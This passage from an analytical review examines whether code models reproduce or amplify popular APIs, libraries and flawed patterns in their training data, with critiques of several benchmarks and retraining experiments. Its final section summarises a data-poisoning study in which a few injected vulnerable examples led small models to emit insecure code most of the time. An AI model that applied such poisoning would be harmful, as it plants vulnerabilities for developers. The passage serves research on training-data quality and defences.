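| GPT-4o | 93.66% | 78.67% | 38.58% |

All 12 models did best on high-frequency APIs and worst on low-frequency ones. The percentages are based on 205 high-frequency, 150 medium-frequency and 267 low-frequency tasks, so chance cannot explain GPT-4o's 55-point gap. Its overall rate of 66.4% is less informative because 43% of the tasks use APIs that almost never occur in public code, and a programmer who mostly calls popular APIs would see far fewer invalid calls.

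Increasing model size helped most on APIs of medium frequency. From the smallest DeepSeekCoder to the largest, the rate rose by 47 points for these APIs, 30 for rare ones and 11 for popular ones, where even the smallest model had little room to improve. But a larger size only partly made up for an API being less popular. The largest DeepSeekCoder, with about 25 times as many parameters, did worse on medium-frequency APIs than the smallest did on popular ones.

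General programming skill made little difference for popular APIs. GPT-4o solved 90% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and the largest StarCoder2 model solved 44%, but their scores on high-frequency APIs were only five points apart.

### A valid call can still be insecure

These results support the mildest of the three claims, that models call popular APIs correctly more often than rare ones, if "correctly" means with the right name and acceptable arguments. They provide no evidence about output shares, because Jain and colleagues did not count different ways of using the same API and accepted any suitable API when a task had several.

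Fitting the stub also doesn't make a call secure. A program that uploads a file to S3, Amazon's storage service, can call `put_object` with or without `ACL="public-read"`, an argument that lets anyone on the internet read the file, and both calls would fit the stub.

The errors are a hint that common APIs do not often crowd out rare ones. If they did, a model asked for a rare function should often call a popular one instead, but only 22 of GPT-4o's 164 invalid calls on the low-frequency tasks were to a different function that exists. Another 55 called the right function with the wrong arguments, and 87 called functions that do not exist. CodeGemma, a Google model, wrote `get_latest_upgrade_details` where Azure's function is `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`, apparently by turning the comment "Get latest upgrade details for compose deployment" into a plausible name.

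By contrast, the models that Cipollone and colleagues tested fell back on frequently used functions when they chose the wrong one. This is an interpretation of the errors, however, because the researchers did not report how often each function occurs in training data.

### Complexity, novelty and the counts themselves

Popular APIs may simply be easier to call. To reduce this problem, Jain and colleagues chose APIs so that each band had a similar spread in the number of required arguments. This control is reasonable but incomplete, because optional arguments or a hard-to-guess name can also make a call difficult. The comment "Add a user to an IAM group" nearly spells out the name of the popular function `add_user_to_group`, while the Azure function above is hard to guess from its comment. Other rare functions are easy to guess, such as `send_dtmf_tones` for "Send DTMF tones to the current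 call", but the researchers did not compare how easy the names were to guess in each band.

Their experiments with documentation provide better evidence against complexity as the main explanation. When they gave the smallest StarCoder2 model a short description of the right API and a list of its arguments, its overall rate rose from 41.8% to 87.1%. That leaves about 80 invalid calls out of 622. Even if all 80 were on low-frequency tasks, the model would have succeeded on

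(267 − 80) / 267 ≈ 70%

of those tasks, up from 11.6% without documentation. So most of the rare APIs were not too complicated for the model to call. It lacked the information. Supplying the name alone raised the overall rate to only 52.7%, which suggests that the arguments were a large part of what was missing.

Rarity is harder to separate from novelty. One of the low-frequency examples is an AWS function released in 2023, so models may do badly on it because it is recent. The same band also includes both APIs with no occurrences and APIs with ten, although a model can learn something from ten examples. Comparing only functions released in the same year and reporting separate results for APIs that never occur in the corpus would help.

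The counts also contain errors. Many AWS services have functions with the same name, such as `create_cluster`, and counting by name adds them together. A function from an obscure service can therefore end up in the high-frequency band because a popular service uses the same name. If models do badly on such functions, the true effect of popularity is larger than reported. But if the functions also have similar arguments, training on one may help a model call the other.

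Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their counting is "far from perfect" but consider it reliable because the results match their expectations. That reasoning is circular if the results are then used as evidence that popularity matters. Checking a sample of the counts by hand would have been more convincing.

The Stack v2 is also not GPT-4o's training corpus. OpenAI has not published that corpus, and the model probably learned about cloud APIs from documentation and forum posts too. The counts are still useful as an estimate, because an API's popularity in one large collection of public code is likely to resemble its popularity in another. The Stack v2 matches StarCoder2's training data much more closely, and the gradient for StarCoder2 is at least as steep. The largest StarCoder2 model also predicted the tokens of the correct API much better for high-frequency APIs than for low-frequency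 ones, so the effect is present in the model's probabilities as well as in its greedy answers.

### When the wrong documentation arrives

In practice, a search program has to find the right documentation, and it can fail. In the main experiments, Jain and colleagues had the model write a first attempt at the API call, used that attempt to search the documentation, and put one page into the prompt before the model tried again. They set the search to return the right page half the time.

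They also tested a selective version, which added a page only if the first attempt called a function that doesn't exist or if the model gave any token in the function's name a probability below 0.8.

| Model and documentation | High frequency | Medium | Low | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 93.7% | 78.7% | 38.6% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o, always | 54.6% | 53.3% | 47.9% | 51.4% |
| GPT-4o, selective | 94.1% | 82.0% | 55.4% | 74.6% |
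| StarCoder2 15B, none | 88.8% | 57.3% | 24.7% | 53.7% |
| StarCoder2 15B, always | 69.8% | 58.7% | 49.4% | 58.4% |
| StarCoder2 15B, selective | 88.8% | 58.7% | 46.4% | 63.3% |

Documentation helped both models with rare APIs, even though half of the pages were wrong, but it did serious harm with popular ones. GPT-4o's average rate on popular APIs fell from its usual 94% to 54.6%. If it stayed at 94% when given the right page, its rate with a wrong page must have been only about 16%. So one misleading page can stop a model from calling an API that it has learned well enough to call almost every time. The prompt presented the page as a reference to use, which probably made this worse. For the smallest StarCoder2 model, the search had to find the right page more than 80% of the time to avoid reducing the rate for popular APIs.

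*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested whether models hold on more firmly to what they have seen often, using prompts that stated a false capital for a country and then asked for its capital. In 17 of 31 models, the true capital won out more often for countries whose names are common in text. But this tendency disappeared in two of the larger models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. The paper suggests that models trained on far more data may store even rare facts firmly. Alternatively, the general frequency of a country's name, which the paper used as its measure, may not match the training data. A false statement about a capital also differs from a page about another API, which can be accurate but irrelevant.

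Selective documentation avoided most of the harm. GPT-4o received a page for 3% of the tasks with popular APIs and 51% of those with rare ones, although the procedure didn't use the frequency counts. The model's uncertainty was therefore a useful sign that it didn't know an API. Models don't always act on this uncertainty by themselves. When Cipollone and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web search tool for 16,444 PyTorch tasks, it never used the tool.

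### Facts counted in open corpora

Studies of factual recall can test the popularity claim more cleanly, because a fact usually has one right answer and some corpora are fully open. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the model OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. It counted the documents in the model's training corpus, Dolma, that mention both parts of each fact, such as "France" and "Paris". The logarithm of this count correlated at 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled the fact.

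That figure overstates how well frequency predicts whether the model will recall an individual fact. OLMo recalled about 80% of the English facts, so always predicting success would have been right about 80% of the time. The best simple frequency rule, which predicted success when at least 108 documents mentioned both parts of a fact, was right 82% of the time. In other languages, the model recalled some rare facts mainly because their English versions were common. Similarly, a code model may work out a rare function's arguments from a popular function in the same library.

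Merullo and colleagues found that the amount of exposure a model needs depends partly on the model. In OLMo-7B, a linear map closely approximated how the model recalled a type of fact once the subjects and objects of those facts had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B, and the timing of the examples during training did not matter. With only three models, it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to size. The researchers could also use a model's internal representations to estimate how often it had seen a term. If this works for code, it could give rough counts of API popularity for models with public weights but secret training data.

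More recent models still recall rare things less well. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list scholarly references on 24 topics and scored whether they were real and relevant. For 16 of the models, they fitted the formula

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The two variables explained 60% of the variation. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works.

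According to this formula, making a model ten times larger compensates for a topic being about 1,600 times rarer, since 1.48/0.46 ≈ 3.2 and 10^3.2 ≈ 1,600. Increasing model size compensated for far less rarity in CloudAPIBench. One likely reason is that the models could choose which papers to list, and even a narrow topic may have a few well-known ones. A programmer who needs a particular rare function can't substitute a well-known one. The number of works on a topic is also a rough proxy for how often any one paper appears in the training data.

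All of these studies are observational. Frequent facts and popular APIs differ from rare ones in many ways besides frequency, so isolating its effect requires an experiment that changes how often the same item appears in a model's training data.

### Rare, new and relocated APIs in recent tests

Cipollone and colleagues found a gap between changed and stable APIs even in GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose training data extends beyond the release of every library version tested. The timing of the releases alone therefore doesn't explain the gap. The researchers attribute it to how much code for each version had accumulated by the time of training, but they did not count that code.

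The gap between stable and changed functions has narrowed in newer models. In a test of naming PyTorch functions from their descriptions, GPT-4.1 scored 85% on stable functions and 60% on changed ones, while GPT-5.5 scored 92% and 84%.

If an API has moved, its popularity can even make a model less likely to write a valid call. In an example from Majdoub and colleagues, GPT-5.2 had to use LangChain, a popular framework for building applications on language models, to write a program that answers questions about a PDF file. It chose a suitable class, `PyPDFLoader`, but imported it from a location that LangChain no longer uses. In 100 files that older models wrote for such frameworks, 93 of the 228 library errors were wrong import locations, and only 28 were imports of things that do not exist. With rare cloud APIs, by contrast, invented functions were the main problem. A count by function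 name does not separate examples that use an API's old import location from examples that use the new one.

Private libraries are the extreme case of rarity because public training data contains no examples of them. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) reports that models often fail to call these libraries or call them incorrectly. Searching the documentation found only a small fraction of the APIs each task required. As in the cloud experiments, the search results could also steer a model toward the wrong APIs.

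*Mitigating API Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Mali, 2026) presents a much larger benchmark for AWS, with 7,784 tasks on 1,946 APIs. The pass rate was 84.8% without help and 98.4% with compact descriptions of the APIs, and most failures involved invalid or missing arguments. These overall rates do not show whether the failures were still concentrated among rare APIs. Nobody seems to have published CloudAPIBench results by frequency band for current models.

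## Which libraries models choose when several would do

The cloud tasks mostly tested whether a model could call a particular service, but a programmer who asks for a chart or a web server often leaves the choice of library to the model. That choice comes before any usage pattern, but it can be studied the same way, by asking whether a library's share of the model's output matches or exceeds its share of the training corpus. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) measured such choices in eight models, all now old, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 3B.

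### Libraries in benchmark answers

The researchers took Python tasks from BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems with reference solutions. They removed tasks whose descriptions named a library used in the reference solution, which left 525. They had each model answer every task three times and instructed it to "choose, import and use at least one external library". They counted a library as used for a task if at least one of the three answers imported it.

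Every model's three most-used libraries were NumPy (numerical arrays), pandas (data tables) and Matplotlib (charts). Each model used 32 to 39 libraries in total. The reference solutions to the same tasks used only 34, so the small number reflects the benchmark more than the models. Twist and colleagues consider it a lack of diversity, since more than 7,000 Python libraries had over 100,000 downloads in July 2025.

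The table, calculated from the study's counts, shows the percentage of tasks for which each library was used.

| Library | Reference solutions | Average of eight models | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| pandas | 44% | 46% | 40–49% |
| NumPy | 42% | 56% | 39–71% |
| Matplotlib | 41% | 51% | 48–53% |
| scikit-learn | 19% | 17% | 15–18% |
| SciPy | 12% | 9% | 6–12% |
| seaborn | 8% | 6% | 4–11% |
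| Requests | 5% | 6% | 5–6% |
| NLTK | 3% | 4% | 2–5% |

NumPy and Matplotlib gain share relative to the reference solutions, while scikit-learn, SciPy and seaborn lose it. The gains are less reliable evidence of amplification than the losses, because a model had three chances to import a library for each task and the reference solution had only one. NumPy's share of individual answers would be 56% if the three answers to a task always agreed, but 19%, well below the reference, if only one of the three used it each time. Counting individual answers could only make the losses larger. Pandas, the most common library in the reference solutions, hardly gains at all.

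Twist and colleagues also argue that models often use NumPy when they don't need it. Of the tasks for which a model imported NumPy, 35% to 45% had a reference solution without it. But a reference solution is only one way to do a task. GPT-4o mini used NumPy for 133 tasks where the reference did not, and it never used NumPy in its answers to 39 tasks where the reference did, so if those answers are correct, the reference didn't need NumPy for those tasks either.

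The prompt required an external library, which may have encouraged some of this. One task asks for the averages of some lists of random integers, which Python can calculate without an external library. A model that has to import one anyway might well pick NumPy. But when the researchers dropped the requirement for two of the models, the same libraries were still the most common. The models imported far fewer external libraries only when the prompt told them to use the standard library unless an external one was strictly necessary.

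### One hundred answers to the same request

In a second test, the researchers asked each model 100 times to write the initial code for each of five projects. For a database project, every model used SQLAlchemy in at least 99% of its answers. For a web server, the models used Flask in 88% of answers on average and FastAPI in 9%. For distributed computing, they used Dask in 52% and Ray in 16%.

Twist and colleagues point out that FastAPI and Ray were gaining GitHub stars faster than Flask and Dask. Stars measure interest in a library, not the amount of code that uses it. Flask came out in 2010, eight years before FastAPI, so it had longer to accumulate examples, and Flask's 88% could be close to its share of the training corpus. To find out, someone would have to find the code there that starts a web server and count how much of it uses each library.

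Even without such a count, repeated answers can show what the corpus share would have to be. Suppose a model reproduces a library's corpus share s exactly and its answers are independent. The probability that all 100 answers use the library is s¹⁰⁰, which is at least 5% only if

s ≥ 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.97

Claude 3.5 Sonnet used PyTorch in all 100 answers to the deep learning request. GPT-4o mini used TensorFlow in 97 and PyTorch in 3. If both models chose libraries as often as they appear in their training data, PyTorch's share would have to be at least 97% in one corpus and roughly 3% in the other. That seems unlikely, because Anthropic and OpenAI probably trained on much of the same public code. Both models also ran at a temperature of 1, which leaves the learned probabilities unchanged.

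At least one of the two models must therefore be choosing a library far more or less often than the library's corpus share would predict. This is the study's best evidence against proportional reproduction, but it is weaker evidence for amplification, because one of the models could be choosing the *less* common library almost every time.

### Python as the default language

The researchers also tested which programming language the models chose when the prompt didn't specify one. On six sets of programming problems, the models used Python for 90% to 97% of tasks. The researchers then asked for five projects they considered poorly suited to Python, such as a low-latency trading platform. Python was still the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. The study's 58% figure is the share of these combinations, not of individual answers. No model used Rust, although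 it would have suited several of the projects.

Python had the most contributors on GitHub for the first time in 2024, so Twist and colleagues doubt that an even sample of GitHub would produce such a strong preference for Python. They suggest that model developers either put extra Python in the training corpus or encourage it in later training. If the corpus is mostly Python, the models could be reproducing it in proportion, which would fit the hypothesis, whereas a preference added in later training would depart from the corpus.

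In one of the six sets, the task descriptions came from comments in Java code, but six of the eight models used Python for more of these tasks than Java. A comment pasted into a chat has no Java file around it, so the model may treat it like any other request for example code.

### Recommendations and code

Twist and colleagues also asked the models to rank the best languages and libraries for the same projects. The top-ranked language matched the one the model used most in only 7 of 40 cases. For the trading platform, seven models recommended C++ first and the eighth recommended Rust, but seven wrote it mostly in Python and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly used Java.

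The mismatch is compatible with learning from frequency, because a language can be more common in advice than in code. Articles about trading systems may usually recommend C++ even if most example programs online are in Python. The mismatch also shows that the models don't choose Python for lack of information about the alternatives. When the prompt told GPT-4o mini to rank the languages before writing code for the trading platform, it switched from Python to C++ in all 100 answers.

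The study's rank correlations understate how well each model's library recommendations match its actual choices. The correlation was significant in only 9 of 40 cases. None of those was for the database project, even though every model recommended SQLAlchemy first and then used it almost every time. When a model uses only one or two libraries, the ranking is too short to produce a significant result. For the web server, the first recommendation was also the most used library, or tied for most used, for seven of the eight models.

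### Other reasons for a narrow choice

Sampling settings could explain some of the unanimous results. The open-weight models ran at temperatures of 0.6 or 0.7, and some also had a top-p setting, which removes the least probable tokens. Qwen2.5-Coder had a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8, so it sampled only from the most probable tokens that together reached 80%. With these settings, a model that has learned to choose one of two libraries 73% of the time would choose it every time, because the temperature raises that probability to about 80% and top-p then removes the alternative. Qwen's use of Ray in all 100 answers for distributed computing is therefore much weaker evidence of amplification than it seems.

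Raising the temperature did not make the models' choices much more varied, though. Twist and colleagues repeated the language test on two models at temperatures from 0 to 1.5, and Qwen wrote the trading platform in Python every time. *ImportSnare* (2025), a study of attacks on code generation, reports no significant increase in the variety of suggested libraries at temperatures up to 1.

The repeat also raises doubts about the original runs. Qwen had written a parallel processing library in C++ in all 100 answers at its default temperature of 0.7. In the repeat, it used C++ in 31% of answers at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0. Temperature can't explain the difference, because 0.7 lies between those two settings. The hosting service may have changed something, or the 100 answers may not have been independent.

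Models may also write working code more often with popular technologies. In *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five models 3,011 programming problems in each of nine languages. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, solved 80% in Python but 24% in Erlang and 21% in Racket. The researchers also had coding tools build 17 applications with six assigned combinations of frameworks. The popular combinations often worked within three attempts, while many applications in the less popular ones took more than five or never worked. If later training rewards code that runs, it will favor the popular options, even if nobody intends this.

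Libraries that compete directly usually differ much less. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared 188 pairs of similar Python libraries on six models. Code quality differed notably in only 11% of comparisons, and for 86% of the pairs the better library depended on the model. The score averaged five qualities, including readability, so it could hide differences in whether the code worked. Reinforcement learning can turn a modest advantage into a near-total preference, as it did in the mathematics models that settled on one answer format. None of these studies compared a model's library choices before and after such training, which would test this directly.

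Models also tend to favor services sold by the company that made them or by its partners, which has little to do with popularity. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, gave 13 models tasks that several cloud providers' services could handle. They compared the ten models with ties to one of the providers against the three without, which largely cancels out preferences that all models share. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google's services 18.8 percentage points more often than the three unaffiliated models did. Six of the ten affiliated models had a significant preference of this kind, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. Google may train its models on more code for its own services, so frequency could still play a part, but the popularity of those services in public code would not predict the difference between models.

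### Packages that coding agents use

Coding agents working in existing projects use a wider range of libraries than models do in the benchmark answers. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests that five agents submitted to GitHub projects. The agents imported 3,988 external packages, 948 of them in Python. Of the 1,914 Python pull requests that imported an external package, only 125 (7%) imported NumPy, while 42% imported the testing library pytest.

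Twist and Zhang contrast this variety with the earlier results and suggest that project context and greater autonomy lead agents to choose a wider range of libraries. But the proposals covered 1,832 projects in four languages, so more variety would be likely anyway. The agents may also have had few libraries to choose, since a project usually has its libraries already. In the study, only 1.3% of proposals added a new dependency (an external package the project needs).

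That last figure is doubtful. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, used the same collection and counted about 24,000 dependencies added by agents, compared with 2,128 in the other study. They included more languages and about a quarter more proposals, which is not nearly enough to explain the gap. They also found a known vulnerability in 2.5% of the versions agents introduced and 1.6% of those human programmers introduced. Fixing the vulnerability required a major upgrade in 37% of the agents' cases and 13% of the humans'. These differences could mean that agents prefer versions common in older code, but the agents and humans may have been working on different tasks.

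Existing code can strongly override an agent's default. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four newer agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Sol, on six choices between usage patterns, such as whether to return an identifier as a number or as text. Without examples in the project, all four agents preferred the same option for each choice. When all the existing code used the opposite option, they followed it in 359 of 360 trials, though the task had also told them to follow the project's conventions. The location of examples mattered more than their number. Adoption was 96% when three examples were in files for the same kind of data, but 4% when they were in files for another kind.

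An agent's first choice of provider can influence its later choices, so a modest initial preference, whatever its origin, can spread through a whole new project. Catal and colleagues had agents write ten files in sequence, some of them for unrelated tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for Google rose to 39.2 points above that of the unaffiliated models. When it used Google in the first file, it also used Google in about 90% of the later, unrelated files. When the researchers supplied the first file, the agents mostly used the same provider in later files.

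Newer agents may also avoid the choice by writing the feature themselves. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, an industry study, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 open-ended requests. Custom code was the most common single choice and appeared in 12 of 20 categories, but it made up only 12% of all choices. Amplifying, which published the study, reports that Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 wrote custom code more often when given the same requests.

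## Removing or adding flawed examples in training

A model's output can resemble public code for reasons other than frequency, such as Java defaulting to ECB mode. Researchers can control for these by training the same model twice, once on the original data and once without the flawed examples, and giving both versions the same prompts. The tasks, the APIs and their defaults stay the same, so any difference in output must come from the data or from chance variation between training runs. Changes made without retraining, such as adding a security instruction to the prompt, can't isolate the effect of the data in this way.

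Removing examples still changes more than the pattern's frequency. If a researcher deletes every function that uses ECB, ECB's corpus share falls to zero, but `Cipher` also appears less often, and the corpus loses whatever else those functions had in common, such as their age. A researcher also needs more than two versions of the corpus, each with a different share, to find out whether the output share rises in proportion to the corpus share.

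Few researchers have tested how removing or adding flawed training examples affects the quality of generated code. Filtering is possible only when a program can check for the flaw before training and retraining is feasible, according to *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review of quality problems in code models. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), another review, found few studies of data selection that measured the quality of the generated code. It also describes how security training has moved from curated fixes to synthetic data to reinforcement learning. The most direct experiments on frequency therefore use models that are small and old by current standards.

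### DeepSeek-Coder with and without flagged functions

The largest of these experiments used the 1.3-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder. Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*, took Python functions from The Stack, the predecessor of The Stack v2, and kept 5.5 million that had a usable description. They set aside 4.4 million for training and 551,641 for testing. The model receives a description and the function's name and parameters, and must write the whole function.

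The researchers checked the training functions with Semgrep, a static analyser that searches code for known patterns, using 686 rules, 582 of them about security. Semgrep flagged 219,723 functions, or 4.98%, and another 0.84% were not valid Python. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on all the functions and another on the 4,156,154 left after removing both groups. Each copy then wrote functions for the same 551,641 descriptions.

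| | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on everything | Fine-tuned on cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions flagged by Semgrep | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Invalid Python | 15.45% | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| HumanEval problems solved | 39% | 51% | 50% |

Removing about 6% of the training functions thus cut the rate of flagged output by 63%. The researchers report an odds ratio of 6.37 and interpret it as six times higher odds of getting a flagged function from the model trained on everything. The two rates in the table give a much smaller ratio:

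(5.85 / 94.15) / (2.16 / 97.84) ≈ 2.8

The 6.37 accompanies a paired test, which considers only descriptions for which Semgrep flagged one model's function but not the other's. Combined with the overall rates, it implies that only the model trained on everything wrote a flagged function for about 24,100 descriptions, and only the model trained on cleaned data did so for about 3,800. Cleaning the data removed many flaws but also coincided with some new ones, perhaps due to chance variation between the two training runs. The researchers trained only one model on each dataset, so they could not measure that variation.

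The HumanEval scores of 51% and 50% are not significantly different, but the benchmark has only 164 problems, so it could easily miss a small loss. It is also a weak test of whether the model could still call particular libraries correctly. On the large test set, each model reproduced the original function exactly in about 11% of cases, so any general loss of ability was probably small.

In one of the researchers' examples, the description calls for a "hashed column" based on a vehicle's listing number. The model trained on all the data used MD5, and the one trained on cleaned data used SHA-256, as the frequency hypothesis predicts. This hash may have nothing to do with security, as with some of the GitHub projects whose maintainers defended their use of MD5, but the example still suggests that the model's choice depends on which patterns are in its training data.

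Other removals are harder to interpret. The most common security problem Semgrep found was unsafe deserialization, turning stored data back into objects in a way that can let an attacker run code. A function meant to load a file in Python's unsafe `pickle` format can hardly avoid the flagged call. Deleting such a function removes an example of the task as well as the insecure pattern.

### Similar totals, different flaws

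The overall rate of flagged functions is similar in the training data (4.98%) and in the output of the model trained on everything (5.85%), but the agreement disappears when the issues are separated by type. Improta and colleagues also remark on the apparent proportionality of the overall rates. The issue counts in the table are each type's share multiplied by the total.

| Type of issue | Share in training data | Output, trained on everything | Output, trained on cleaned data | Change in number |
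|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | about 20% | 65.4% (47,900) | 61.3% (13,800) | −71% |
| Best practice | about 53% | 25.1% (18,400) | 20.6% (4,600) | −75% |
| Security | about 20% | 6.9% (5,030) | 12.3% (2,760) | −45% |
| Correctness | about 6% | 2.6% (1,880) | 5.7% (1,280) | −32% |
| All issues | 100% | 73,251 | 22,466 | −69% |

Maintainability issues made up about a fifth of the problems in the training data but almost two-thirds of those in the output. Best-practice issues, such as opening a file without specifying its text encoding, made up 53% of the problems in the training data and 25% of those in the output.

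The units differ, however. The researchers mostly describe the training percentages as shares of flagged *functions*, while the output percentages are shares of *issues*, and one function can have several. Flagged functions had 1.4 issues on average in the training data and 2.3 in the output. This can't explain the whole increase in maintainability issues. Even if every additional issue in the flagged training functions had concerned maintainability, that type would have made up only 43% of the training issues:

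(310,051 − 0.8 × 219,723) / 310,051 ≈ 0.43

If the training percentages are treated as shares of issues, maintainability issues rose from about 14 per 1,000 functions in the training data to 87 per 1,000 generated functions. Best-practice issues fell from 37 to 33 and security issues from 14 to 9. The model wrote best-practice issues about as often as the programmers had, and their share of all issues fell mainly because it wrote many more maintainability issues.

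Two kinds of mistake account for most of that increase. The model often left out the parentheses in a method call, writing `self.is_ready` instead of `self.is_ready()`, and it wrote `if` statements that do the same thing whether or not the condition is true. Some of the missing parentheses may be false alarms, because a reader who sees only one function can't always tell whether `is_ready` is a method or a stored value. But both mistakes are rare in human code, and their overall frequency in the training data would not have predicted how often the model made them.

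All these figures combine many kinds of tasks, so they can't test proportional reproduction for a single task such as hashing.

### What remains after cleaning

The cleaned data contained no functions that Semgrep had flagged for security issues, but the model fine-tuned on it still wrote about 2,760 such issues, 55% as many as the model fine-tuned on all the data. Some of these probably come from DeepSeek-Coder's earlier training on 2 trillion tokens, 87% of them code. Before fine-tuning, the model produced roughly 5,150 security issues on the same test, about as many as after fine-tuning on all the data. The fine-tuning examples had at most 1,024 tokens each, so the cleaned set totaled at most about 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.2% of the amount used in earlier training. To find out how much the earlier data contributed, researchers would have to clean it too and train a model from scratch.

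A model can also make a mistake it has never seen. The best evidence is that invalid Python fell only from 7.13% to 6.68% of the output when the researchers removed all the invalid functions Semgrep could find. Few programmers publish code that doesn't run, so these errors probably come more from the limits of a small model than from how often invalid code appeared in its earlier training. Some of the remaining flaws in API usage could have the same cause.

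Semgrep can also miss flaws, both in the training data and in the model's output. The researchers checked 400 of its warnings by hand and confirmed 97.75% of them, but this check didn't cover the flaws Semgrep missed. Those flaws stayed in the "clean" data, and if the model reproduced them, Semgrep probably missed them again. The 2.16% therefore understates how much flawed code the model still wrote.

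Such omissions can be large. In *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (2025), Mou, Deng and colleagues compared the security judgments of several tools with those of human experts, using programs that language models had written for the C and Python scenarios of the 2021 Copilot study. CodeQL's estimate of the share of secure programs was 34 percentage points higher than the experts', and another rule-based tool's was 40 points higher. They did not test Semgrep.

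### Rewriting flawed code instead of deleting it

Rewriting a flawed example, unlike deleting it, keeps the task in the corpus. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Clean Code, Better Models*, did this with code smells, which are signs of poor design that don't stop a program from working. They ran SonarQube, another static analyser, on CodeSearchNet, a public dataset with about 450,000 Python functions, and found 203,180 smells of ten types. A language model then rewrote the affected code, which left 17,075 smells.

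The researchers fine-tuned three models on the original data and again on the rewritten data, and had each version write 1,000 functions. The table shows the number of smells per 100 functions.

| Version of the model | Training data | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite 16B | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | unknown | 15.2 | 13.7 | 12.6 |
| Fine-tuned on original data | 45 | 15.9 | 16.7 | 15.4 |
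| Fine-tuned on rewritten data | 4 | 6.2 | 3.4 | 2.6 |

All three models improved considerably with the rewritten data, so the effect Improta and colleagues found is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But while the rate of smells in the training data fell by a factor of 12, the rate in the output fell by a factor of only 2.6 to 5.9. After training on the original data, the models wrote only about a third as many smells per function as the data contained, possibly because generated functions are shorter and have less room for smells.

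About two-thirds of the smells in the original data were names that broke Python's naming rules. Such names can occur in almost any function, whereas an insecure API call can occur only in certain tasks. The rewriting may also have improved the code in other ways. In a separate test, models fine-tuned on the rewritten data filled in a missing line correctly 6 to 10 percentage points more often than those fine-tuned on the original data. Xue and colleagues therefore tested the effect of better code in general, including fewer smells.

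Mou and colleagues showed how much the choice of training examples can matter, apart from whether the examples are secure. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on synthetic programs that a language model had judged free of vulnerabilities, and the number of secure answers in 54 of the Copilot scenarios rose from 23 to 34. After fine-tuning on a general set of unscreened programming examples instead, the number was 22.

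The screened programs also resembled the test, because the researchers had created them with a method for making new versions of the same scenarios, so this result is weaker support for screening than it looks. On a separate security benchmark, the model scored 26.3% after training on the screened data and 29.1% after training on the unscreened data, both better than the original model's 23.4%. Training on a single dataset with and without the programs that screening rejected would have been a better test.

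### A five-prompt test

In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) trained two copies of CodeT5, a small code model, one on 113,811 Python functions from CodeSearchNet and the other on the same set without the functions flagged as insecure by Bandit, a static analyser for security problems. Bandit flagged 6,965 functions, or about 6%, which left 106,846 for the second copy.

They tested both copies on five tasks where insecure solutions are common, such as running a shell command or encrypting a string. They tried every prompt three times but got the same answer each time, so each model gave only five different answers. Most of these were useless. When asked to run a shell command, the model trained on everything repeated the same two-line check and never ran a command. On the encryption task, neither model wrote code that encrypts.

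Only a database task gave a usable contrast between the two models. The model trained on all the data inserted the username directly into the query, which allows SQL injection. The model trained on the cleaned data used placeholders, the standard protection, though its code repeated the same conditions many times and also needed repairs. Xia and Alalfi call their results weak evidence that cleaning the data makes output more secure. One contrast from one training run is hardly evidence, since chance could easily have produced it.

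### Adding vulnerable examples in several amounts

The studies of cleaned data compare only two versions of each dataset. In *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2023) varied the number of vulnerable examples in eight steps. They wanted to know how easily an attacker could corrupt a model, but their design is also useful for studying frequency.

Their dataset has 823 descriptions paired with short pieces of Python code. Of these descriptions, 255 have both a vulnerable and a safe solution. The researchers sorted these into three groups: 109 involve unchecked input, 73 insecure configuration and 73 poor protection of data, such as weak encryption. In each experiment they replaced between 5 and 40 safe solutions from one group with the vulnerable versions and left the descriptions unchanged. They then trained three small models and tested them on 100 other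 descriptions, with 33 or 34 for each group.

When all the training solutions were safe, none of the models wrote vulnerable code. The share of vulnerable output generally rose with the number of vulnerable examples. It reached about 81% in the most extreme case, where 40 vulnerable examples made up 5.8% of the training data. Cotroneo and colleagues note that this output rate was more than thirteen times the rate in training.

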